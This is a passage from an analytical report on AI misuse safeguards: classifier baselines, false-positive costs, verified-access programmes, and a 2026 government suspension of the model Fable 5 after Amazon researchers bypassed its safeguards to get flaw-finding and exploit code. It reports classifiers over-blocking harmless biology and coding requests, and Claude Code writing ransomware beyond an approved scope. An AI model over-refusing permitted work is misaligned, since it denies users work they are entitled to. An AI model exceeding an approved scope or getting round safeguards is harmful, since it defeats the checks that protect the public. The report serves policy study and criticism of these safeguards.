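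| Highest grade for exploiting such a flaw | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| Working attack on a known Firefox flaw, out of 250 attempts | 131 | 221 | 245 |

The three models are about equally good at finding flaws, but the Mythos models are much better at turning flaws into attacks. This supports Anthropic's choice to let Fable 5.1 search source code for flaws while blocking requests for exploits. Users can already do this kind of search with Opus 5, so blocking it in Fable 5.1 would mostly inconvenience defenders.

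The evidence doesn't support every part of the boundary. The open-source test used programs in which automated tools had already found crashes, so it provides little evidence about the very complex flaws that Anthropic didn't want Fable 5 to find. Fable 5.1 still refuses to look for flaws in compiled programs, whose source code is hidden. Anthropic bases this restriction on its judgement that attackers do this more often than defenders, not on a measurement of how much the model helps. In the Firefox test, Anthropic had removed some of the browser's defences, so a success there is not yet an attack that would work on someone's computer.

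Anthropic's compliance framework puts Mythos 5.1 in the lower of two tiers for cyberattacks, because the model still needs people for large operations and hasn't developed new kinds of attack. As with biology, Anthropic added safeguards before the model reached the higher tier.

### Which tools should a model be compared with?

Whether any of this counts as uplift depends on the baseline. For biology, Anthropic uses a fixed baseline of 2023 and OpenAI uses one of 2021. Anthropic's cyber classifiers use a moving baseline of today's widely available models.

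For biology, the two fixed dates may give similar results. The RAND and OpenAI studies found no significant advantage from the models of 2023 over the internet alone, so adding those models to the baseline should change little. For hacking, today's models are so far ahead of what was available at either date that both would give much the same answer. The moving baseline would give a very different answer from either fixed date.

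For example, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and GLM-5.2 came out in June. Suppose a criminal wants to turn a known flaw into a working attack. The percentages below are invented, but the release dates are real.

| Criminal's chance of success | February 2026 | July 2026 |
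|---|---|---|
| With Opus 4.6 | 20% | 20% |
| With the tools of 2023 | 2% | 2% |
| With the best freely downloadable model | 8% | 20% |
| **Uplift from Opus 4.6 over the tools of 2023** | 18 points | 18 points |
| **Uplift from Opus 4.6 over the best free model** | 12 points | None |

Opus 4.6 is as capable in July as it was in February, so it is still a serious concern when measured against the fixed baseline. It no longer provides any uplift over the moving baseline, because another company has since made the same capability freely available.

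The best argument for a fixed baseline is that without one, developers can point to each other's models to justify releasing their own. If five companies release equally dangerous models in the same week, each can truthfully say that its model adds no danger beyond the other four, even though the five together account for all of the added danger. A fixed baseline also lets outsiders compare assessments from year to year.

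A fixed baseline can require safeguards that no longer protect anyone. If a criminal can download GLM-5.2, blocking the same help in Opus 4.6 makes it less useful to honest users and barely hinders the criminal. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that involved building exploits. A moving baseline accounts for models like GLM-5.2 and directs the developer's effort towards abilities that attackers can't get elsewhere.

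But a released model isn't always practical to use. Running a very large model privately takes money and some skill, and many would-be attackers will use whatever is already on their phone. A developer that uses a moving baseline should therefore ask what its likely attackers would switch to, which is harder than checking what has been released.

The choice also depends on how quickly defenders can respond. Once a software company has fixed a flaw, a model's ability to exploit it matters much less, so it makes sense for the cyber baseline to move. Biological defense is slower, since a vaccine can take months or years to reach people. A dangerous biological ability remains dangerous after every company's models have it, which is a good reason to keep the biological baseline fixed, even when a refusal by one company no longer prevents much.

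The two baselines can lead to opposite conclusions about the same safeguard, as with Anthropic's fallback. On most interfaces, when the classifiers block a cyber request to Fable 5.1, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 therefore gives no cyber uplift over Opus 4.8, which is probably right. Yet in CAISI's tests, with the outer safeguards off, Opus 4.8 earned 38% of the available marks for building browser exploits, against 21% for GLM-5.2. Opus 4.8 is itself a large step up from the tools of 2023, and its own safeguards have to prevent misuse.

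## Who is wrongly blocked, and does verified access help?

Almost everyone a biology or cyber classifier blocks is innocent. This would be true even of an excellent classifier, because attackers are so rare among a model's users.

In the earlier example, a model received a billion biology requests a year, and 5,000 of them came from people planning an attack. Those numbers were illustrative, and so are the error rates here. Suppose a classifier blocks 99% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. It then blocks 4,950 harmful requests and about 10 million harmless ones, or roughly 2,000 harmless requests for each harmful one. Cutting the false positives tenfold would still leave a ratio of about 200 to 1. For half of the blocks to be correct, the classifier could block no more than about one in 200,000 harmless requests.

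People who ask the most questions are wrongly blocked most often. If 1% of legitimate questions are blocked, someone who asks one biology question a month has an 89% chance of getting through a year without a block. A biologist who asks 100 a month has a 63% chance of at least one block in any given month. These figures assume that errors fall at random, but questions about viruses and toxins look more like an attack than questions about photosynthesis do. A vaccine researcher will therefore be wrongly blocked far more often than a plant biologist who asks the same number of questions.

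A wider safety margin makes the ratio much worse. The first two rows of the table use the error rates of the hypothetical classifier from earlier, and the last row adds a developer that blocks nearly everything.

| Danger score above which requests are blocked | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless blocks per harmful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 500 | 10 million | About 2,200 |
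| 50 | 100 | 120 million | About 24,500 |
| 5 | 5 | 950 million | About 190,000 |

Lowering the cutoff from 80 to 50 stops 400 more harmful requests but produces 110 million more false positives, or 275,000 for each additional harmful request stopped. Lowering it again to 5 produces about 8.7 million more for each.

Whether a wider margin is worthwhile depends on how much each block costs. In the worked example, 5,000 harmful requests led to 5,000 expected deaths, so stopping one request avoids about one death, if harm falls in proportion to the requests stopped. If each innocent user loses a dollar's worth of time, moving the cutoff from 80 to 50 costs $275,000 per death avoided. US regulators commonly value a prevented death at more than $10 million, so the move is easily worthwhile by that standard. Moving the cutoff from 50 to 5 costs $8.7 million per death avoided, and would no longer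 be worthwhile if the average block cost two dollars. A researcher who loses an afternoon loses far more than two dollars' worth of time, though fallback reduces the loss for anyone who only needed a simple answer.

The case for blocking innocent users depends on an estimate of how much the model would help attackers, and people who doubt that estimate have little reason to accept the blocks.

### Fable 5's biology blocks

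Anthropic started near the bottom row of that table when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026. It deliberately blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model, because its tests indicated that Fable 5 could give a malicious user abilities they could not find elsewhere. HLTH (2026), a health industry outlet, reported that the company no longer considered its existing bioweapons safeguards sufficient because it was worried about "well-resourced malicious actors".

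Anthropic had promoted the model as far ahead of its rivals in drug discovery, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, but AI researchers objected when they learned that it would pass questions on biological and chemical research to an earlier model. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* describes the over-blocking as a running joke and reports that harmless questions stopped some users' sessions mid-task.

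An anonymous biologist made the fullest complaint in *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post published by Cremieux. If every new model had Fable 5's safeguards, the biologist wrote, people could not ask about their own health or their undergraduate coursework, and a past interest in biology might be enough to get every question refused. The biologist objected mainly to Anthropic's evidence for the blocks, which comes from biosecurity tests whose questions, settings and answers outsiders can't inspect. To argue that nobody should trust the quality of these tests without seeing them, the biologist examined a public Anthropic test of bioinformatics and found apparent errors, including a question about a "human organ" whose data consisted of mouse genes.

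The biologist concedes that some of these criticisms may be mistaken. Errors in a bioinformatics test are also weak evidence about separate tests of weapons work. The complaint about secrecy is stronger. Anthropic has good reason not to publish questions about weapons, but it could let more outsiders examine them privately.

Anthropic replies that it knew the blocks would frustrate biologists and accepted this because misuse could be catastrophic. The alternative was to hold Fable 5 back from everyone for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. This argument is convincing for a temporary measure, because a delay would also have left biologists without the model, but it becomes less convincing the longer the blocks last.

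### What the August revision changed

Anthropic trains its biology classifier using what it calls a constitution, a set of rules for what content to block and what to allow. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote these rules to include detailed exceptions for harmless uses and sought comments from experts inside and outside the company. It then used the rules to produce new training data, retrained the classifier, and checked that the classifier still flagged harmful and dual-use research.

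In Anthropic's testing, the August revision cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Fable 5 could now explain a blood test, discuss symptoms, teach a biology lesson and give doctors more help. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

An 85% cut doesn't show how many blocks remain. If the launch version blocked 95 of every 100 biology questions, the new one would still block about 14. The figure also doesn't cover researchers' main complaint, because Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only when the content is outside the classifier's intended scope, and dual-use research is inside it. When a vaccine researcher's virology question goes to Opus 5, that doesn't count as a false positive, even though she is as innocent as a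 student asking about cell division.

Anthropic has also described the figure in two ways. In August, it called the figure a reduction in biology-related fallbacks. In September, *Made with Fable 5.1* described it as a reduction in how often the classifiers fire on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Both descriptions can be true if elementary questions caused nearly all the fallbacks, but in that case the revision barely helped professionals.

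Anthropic found that the retrained classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful content but gave no miss rate, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from a more accurate classifier and how much from a narrower margin.

Even scientists Anthropic sponsored had to use weaker models. Clinical Research News' *Anthropic Announces Rare Disease Research Claude Grants* (2026) reported in July that grantees could spend their credits on Claude Opus or other generally available models approved for biology. The next month, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists worldwide, but biologists and chemists would still be limited to Opus models.

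Protein design results give some idea of what blocked users were missing. Anthropic had outside laboratories test proteins designed by Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. Nearly half of the proteins bound to their targets, compared with a typical 10 to 15%. But the gap between Mythos and Opus may not last. Anthropic reports that on a later protein design test, Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6% and Mythos 5.1 scored 79.1%. If the gap closes, what blocked users miss would depend largely on Opus's own safeguards, as with cyber fallbacks.

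### Complaints from security researchers

In April 2026, a security researcher asked Claude Code about new options for git hooks, scripts that run automatically at certain points when a programmer manages code. Helton (2026) recounts in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* that the tool refused with an error message saying the request "appears to violate our Usage Policy". Nothing in Helton's description suggests that it did. The message presented the block as a sign of a violation, which Anthropic's current policy does not do.

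Anthropic relaxed these safeguards in September too. It gives two different measures of the effect, saying in one place that the new version produces 60% fewer false positives and in another that Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of the drop in interventions came from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 search for software flaws. Blocking such a search used to be correct by Anthropic's standard, so allowing it reduces interventions without making the classifier more accurate.

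The remaining blocks affect ordinary programming. On the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The two differ only in their safeguards, so the five-point gap presumably comes from tasks that the safeguards interrupted. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) states that the company's generally available models "block most cyber work" and offers defenders verified access as the remedy.

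### How verified access works

A developer that knows more about a user can answer more of that user's requests without loosening its safeguards for everyone. Since October 2026, the Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it covers | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers |
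| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Users allowed | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Anthropic asks individuals for a government identity document and sometimes a live selfie. A penetration testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm with neither needs a year-old business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent client work. Anthropic works with the US government to review every application for Specialized Access.

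Approval loosens the classifiers, but the usage policy still applies "in full". The bank's tester from the earlier example could get her exploit with Red Team Access. If she then used it on another bank without permission, she would break the same rule that applies to unverified customers.

Some activities stay forbidden in every tier:

- mass destruction of data or devices
- denial-of-service attacks
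- damage in the physical world
- extortion
- election interference
- any request with a stated malicious intent

Verification therefore doesn't restore everything the usage policy seems to permit. The policy exempts security testing on a company's own systems, which could include flooding its website with traffic to see whether it stays up, but no access tier allows denial-of-service attacks. Approval also covers only an organisation's own systems at first. A firm that wants to test its clients' systems must apply separately, and it can't yet offer a product in which clients prompt the model themselves.

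The Life Sciences Verification Program does the same for biology. It gives approved professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards designed for research and development. Anthropic keeps its other safeguards in place. The company developed the programme with the US government and had enrolled its first participants by late August. In November, it offered Mythos 5.2 through both programmes.

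OpenAI has several programmes for biology. Under OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, organisations may use its main models only for the research described in their approved applications, and must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. They must also cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties if someone uses the access in breach of the terms, except for government bodies that cannot legally agree to this. GPT-Rosalind, a more capable life sciences model, has its own application, OpenAI's *Request access*, which asks for research with a clear public benefit, a named person accountable for safety, and a government ID check.

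OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards cause "high friction for some researchers". Through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, selected institutions can get more detailed answers on dual-use topics. OpenAI still blocks help with weaponisation and, like Anthropic, keeps its usage policies in effect. For computer security, OpenAI runs Trusted Access for Cyber. Liu, a user enrolled in that programme, compares it to Anthropic's in the blog post *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*.

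### Small and foreign laboratories

OpenAI admits only organisations to its biology programmes and expects them to have the controls of a large institution. A university department may have someone who can monitor insider threats, but a three-person start-up probably doesn't. Special access also requires an existing service agreement. *Mythos the rise of AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that biology should not be limited to companies that can pay for it, and mentions treatments for diseases that affect only a few people a year.

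OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* offers sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind for trusted developers who build tools against biological threats. This removes the cost, but OpenAI still has to select the developers. Anthropic's cyber programme is easier for small applicants, since individuals can get Defense Access on an ordinary paid plan, but life scientists blocked by Fable have no equally simple route.

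Foreign laboratories were worse off, because in September only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, though Anthropic was working with the US government to admit international partners. A Brazilian team studying a local outbreak would have had to use Opus, even if the team had an excellent biosafety record. This wasn't entirely Anthropic's choice, because the government had used export controls in June to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5. But Anthropic had earlier extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, so it evidently can vet applicants abroad.

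Excluding whole countries, like setting a very wide safety margin, blocks legitimate work. Even the research efforts Anthropic linked to adversarial states were mostly ordinary civilian science. There is less reason still to exclude allied countries.

### Companies as gatekeepers

Verified access gives a private company a say in which scientists can use the best tools. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies, and OpenAI can end access without a refund. Applicants whom Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic decides again. A laboratory may have to describe unpublished research to a developer that also designs proteins. A European grid operator that applies for Specialized Access would discuss possible attacks on its own grid with a US company that consults the US government.

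Helton compares these checks to those US law requires of banks, which must verify a customer's identity, learn what normal activity looks like and watch risky customers more closely. The comparison supports the idea of vetting, but banks answer to regulators if they vet customers badly. Helton also finds it unclear whether Anthropic wants to prevent attacks or to protect itself from lawsuits after one, though it could easily want both.

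There is very little public evidence on how well the vetting works. Anthropic's programme page gives target times and mentions high demand for Red Team Access, but it doesn't include approval rates, the number of customers removed for abuse, or how often approved users are still blocked. Anthropic does warn approved users to expect some blocks. Helton gained access within a few days, before the programme had tiers, and thought the process "wasn't exactly robust".

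Helton's experience after approval is more worrying. The approval covered dual-use security work and excluded ransomware, yet Claude Code then wrote ransomware. In this case, loosening the safeguards for legitimate work seems to have loosened them for ransomware too. This was one user with an older model, Opus 4.7, and Anthropic has since rebuilt the programme.

### Stolen and misused access

A verified account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one. Anthropic therefore makes organisations attest that they use multi-factor authentication and replace access keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, even Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys. The higher tiers also require background checks and organisation-controlled devices. If a customer on Anthropic's developer platform exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose access until the customer is back within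 the limit.

These controls would shorten a campaign like the month-long one a political hacker ran on stolen keys. They would help less against an attack as fast as the 2025 espionage campaign, because a thief could do a lot with a key that lasted a week. Also, an attestation is only the customer's word that the controls exist.

An approved user who turns malicious is harder to stop, because they have passed the checks and know how to make their work look routine. In biology, a few such people could matter more than millions of unverified users. Imagine a programme with 50,000 scientists, of whom one in a million would attempt an attack in a given year. Because they are skilled and face fewer safeguards, the model raises their chance of success by five percentage points. With 100,000 deaths per attack, as in the earlier example, the programme adds

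50,000 × 1/1,000,000 × 0.05 × 100,000 = 250

expected deaths a year. That is five times the 50 deaths that the developer accepted from the general public after safeguards. To bring the programme down to the same level, vetting, monitoring and the remaining blocks would together have to stop four out of five would-be attackers.

The result depends heavily on the guess that one scientist in a million is dangerous. If the rate were the same as for the general public in that example, the programme would add only 25 deaths, and faster vaccine research could plausibly save many more lives than that. Identity checks don't show which guess is closer to the truth. They can establish that an applicant works at a real laboratory, but the scientists in the cases Anthropic published in September were working researchers too.

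## When a bypass was judged by both standards

In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government judged the same safeguard failure by different standards, and Fable 5 was offline for nearly three weeks while they argued.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. A source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and nobody had objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. On Thursday evening, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past the model's safeguards. Once they had done so, the model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

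On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, without success. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a national security threat but giving no details. A letter at 5:21 p.m. imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone. The United States had never used these powers to restrict an AI model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) from CNAS, a Washington think tank.

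The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

### What the bypass gave away

The safeguard failed if the test is whether it let through a request it should have blocked. Anthropic doesn't dispute that, but it calls the bypass a borderline case that reached only the safety margin, where the classifiers block requests that are probably harmless.

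Anthropic mainly argued that the bypass gave attackers no uplift beyond what weaker models already offered. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, issued on the day of the withdrawal, the company described the flaws as minor and already known, and wrote that other public models could find them without any bypass. After more testing, it reported that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, had found the same flaws. All eight models it tried, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same exploit code.

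Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, largely agreed. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions an ordinary defender would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. Anthropic had given her the report to review, but she said the company wasn't paying her, according to an account quoted on the programmer Willison's blog (2026).

Anthropic made the comparison with weaker models itself and doesn't explain how much direction it gave them. A model that is told which file contains a flaw has a much easier job than one searching a whole program. Moussouris's opinion supports the claim that the work was routine, but it doesn't replace an independent test of the weaker models.

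Under the categories Anthropic published in July, most of what Amazon's researchers obtained was inside the safety margin, because other tools could find the same flaws. The exploit code was probably beyond the margin, since the categories make no exception for exploits that other models can write. Anthropic can still argue that the code did no harm because Haiku 4.5 could write it, but that argument is about uplift and would hold wherever the company had drawn the margin.

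### The government's side

A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" about the release. The source said the shutdown would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. CNAS similarly attributes the export controls to Anthropic's failure to fix the bypass and disable access immediately.

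An administration official also told Axios that the government didn't consider other models national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar set by Mythos. That bar amounts to a capability threshold. Both sides were reasoning about what a model could add, but Anthropic looked at what this bypass had released, while the government looked at what Fable 5 might do if more of its safeguards failed.

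The government's concern was reasonable, because a bypass is also evidence about how strong the safeguards are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a minor bypass raises the chance of someone finding a universal jailbreak within a month from 1% to 3%, and that a universal jailbreak would cause $10 billion in damage before the developer fixed it. The minor bypass would then add $200 million in expected damage, even if everything it released was already available elsewhere.

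Evidence is mixed on how close anyone was to a universal jailbreak. Anthropic wrote that testers from the company, the US and UK governments and private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5 without finding one. But CNAS notes that, according to Anthropic's documentation for the model, the UK's AI Security Institute built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks by AI agents within days. Anthropic evidently didn't count that jailbreak as universal. In April, the institute had needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5.

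Even if the risk was real, a total shutdown may have been too strong a response. Anthropic argued that every safeguard in the industry has similar gaps, so recalling a model over one narrow bypass would halt almost all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. The official's remark about Mythos partly answers this, because the standard would apply only to the most capable models. But Anthropic's warning will apply to more companies as they reach that level. A person familiar with the events called the result a "de-facto licensing regime".

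Outsiders can't easily judge the complaint about seriousness, because the people who made it spoke anonymously and the letter to Anthropic didn't specify the danger. Anthropic also had a fair complaint about being given 90 minutes to respond to a threat that nobody would describe. It supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

### What the new classifier fixed

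Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and that the output in the remaining cases isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. CAISI tried both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

The 99% figure covers one technique, and Anthropic gives no rate for variations on it. If exactly 1% of attempts got through and each attempt was independent, someone who tried about 70 times would have an even chance of succeeding at least once.

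In exchange, the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Anthropic hasn't published how many more.

Blocked requests fall back to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had found could identify the same flaws and write the same exploit code. Unless Opus's own safeguards intervene, the user may still get much the same help. The new classifier therefore fixed the failure if the standard is whether Fable 5 answers requests it should block, but it did very little to reduce uplift and interrupted programmers more often.

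This supports the critics who accuse developers of switching standards. Anthropic blocked these requests out of caution, then argued when the block failed that the answers were harmless. The two positions are compatible if a bypass can get through the safety margin without reaching anything dangerous. Anthropic warned at launch that it had tuned the safeguards to be cautious. But it published the detailed categories only after Fable 5 returned, so in June nobody outside the company could have checked where the margin ended.

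The government's decision to lift the controls doesn't show which side was right about the bypass. By then, Anthropic had the new classifier and had promised to give officials earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, notify them quickly of significant jailbreaks, and contribute staff and computing power to joint research. Officials may have accepted the argument about uplift, or they may have rejected it and lifted the controls because of the fix.

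A month later, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, measured what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. Because the test came after the new classifier, it can't establish how strong the safeguards were in June. Withstanding one test is also limited reassurance. Five days later, FAR.AI's chief executive co-wrote an article that mentioned a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol.

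### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic concluded from the dispute that developers and governments needed a common way to rate jailbreaks. In early July, it published Cyber Jailbreak Severity, a draft scale for computer security that it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing. An assessor scores each jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
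|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level results, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works for | A single flaw | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work it takes to turn a known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
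| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could get the technique | Months of specialist work, kept confidential | Already public |

The first criterion concerns skill at hacking and the third concerns skill at using language models, so a jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other. Unreliable results lower the score for capability gain because the attacker still needs an expert to identify which results are useful.

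The assessor adds up the scores to get one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Mitchell (2026) gives two of Anthropic's examples in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safeguards across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, while a simple database attack like those in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

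Assessors may raise the level given by the sum but not lower it. They might raise it if a jailbreak reveals an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding it that month, when no other tool could, and another model finding it today. The scores below are invented, apart from the zero.

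| | December 2021 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 | 0 |
| Breadth | 1 | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponization | 3 | Not scored |
| Discoverability | 2 | Not scored |
| **Result** | Total of 10, well above the lowest level | CJS-0 |

The model does the same thing in both columns. The rating falls because every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so an attacker no longer needs the jailbreak to find it. A company that never patched its servers is still at risk, but a jailbroken model doesn't add to that risk.

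On Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass resembles the right-hand column. Its capability gain would be zero, so the scale would rate it as informational, even though the finding led to all users losing access to a model for nearly three weeks. The scoring therefore reflects Anthropic's side of the dispute and has no criterion for the government's concern that a harmless bypass may be a sign of weak safeguards. An assessor might raise the rating to account for that concern, but the draft doesn't make clear whether assessors can do so once scoring has stopped at zero.

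### Who should do the scoring

The result depends on the first score, which depends on the baseline. The draft uses the tools available at the time of assessment, so the baseline changes over time. It seems to leave open whether those tools include other companies' jailbroken models. If they do, one developer's weak safeguards lower the severity of other developers' failures, because an attacker who can jailbreak a rival's model for $300 gains less from bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, at least for tasks both models can do.

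The developer also has a strong reason to score the capability gain as zero. To justify that score, it needs only one widely available model that can reproduce the result, and it chooses which models to test and how to prompt them. The rule against lowering the rating doesn't prevent this, because it takes effect after someone has scored the gain.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers already have reason to play down jailbreaks. Companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Each also grades reports by its own rubric, often unpublished, so a finding that one company considers grave may be treated as minor by another. Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI in October 2025, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an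 automated reply. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, writes that companies contest severity and set their own timetables for fixes even with FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's scale and want other developers to join in and extend it to other dangers. They also want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert. Company leaders would have to sign off whenever they overruled the expert, and the totals would be made public. Eventually, they would like an outside clearinghouse to grade reports and coordinate fixes, as the CERT Coordination Center has done for software flaws since 1988. In June, an appeal could have allowed an independent expert to repeat the comparison with weaker models.

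Biology needs such a system at least as much. Anthropic's scale covers only cyberattacks, as does the reporting channel it opened for Fable 5. Researchers who use that channel sign no confidentiality agreement and may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. In its programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks, participants may not disclose findings without Anthropic's consent, even after the problem is resolved. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to government pressure over Fable 5, not to the severity of the risks. Secrecy is easier to justify in biology because publishing a jailbreak could help someone make a weapon, but that doesn't explain why a jailbreak must stay secret indefinitely after it has been fixed.

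CNAS would instead have CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each jailbreak, test it against other companies' models and rate it. They would rate how widely the jailbreak works, how dangerous the released content is, how many people could obtain the technique, and whether it works only in a single exchange or also in long tasks by AI agents. Anthropic's draft has no separate criterion for the last of these, though it matters a great deal when the danger is a model that runs whole attacks. CNAS also gives a low rating to abilities that are already available, but it continues the assessment after that. Government assessors wouldn't be neutral either, since an administration that has just pulled a model offline has a reason to defend that decision. Publishing the evidence would help with both problems.

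*Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, calls for an independent body to run the scale. It suggests OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance and is already developing a scoring system for AI flaws. Its author discloses being a founding member of that project. The article also warns that a jailbreak score could mislead in the same way as CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 rating for software flaws. Organisations used CVSS for years to decide which flaws to repair first, even though it doesn't account for whether anyone is exploiting them. The same jailbreak technique is far more serious against a model that controls a company's servers than against a customer service chatbot, and none of Anthropic's criteria accounts for the difference.

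In November, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a system that rates jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, three of Anthropic's four criteria (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The Forum's executive director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in June that its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The proposal therefore involves two large developers that Anthropic hadn't named as partners, but xAI and Moonshot are not members. The Forum's system is still a proposal, and no government appears to have adopted either it or Anthropic's. In another dispute like the one in June, officials would not be bound by a developer's finding that a bypass produced no capability gain.
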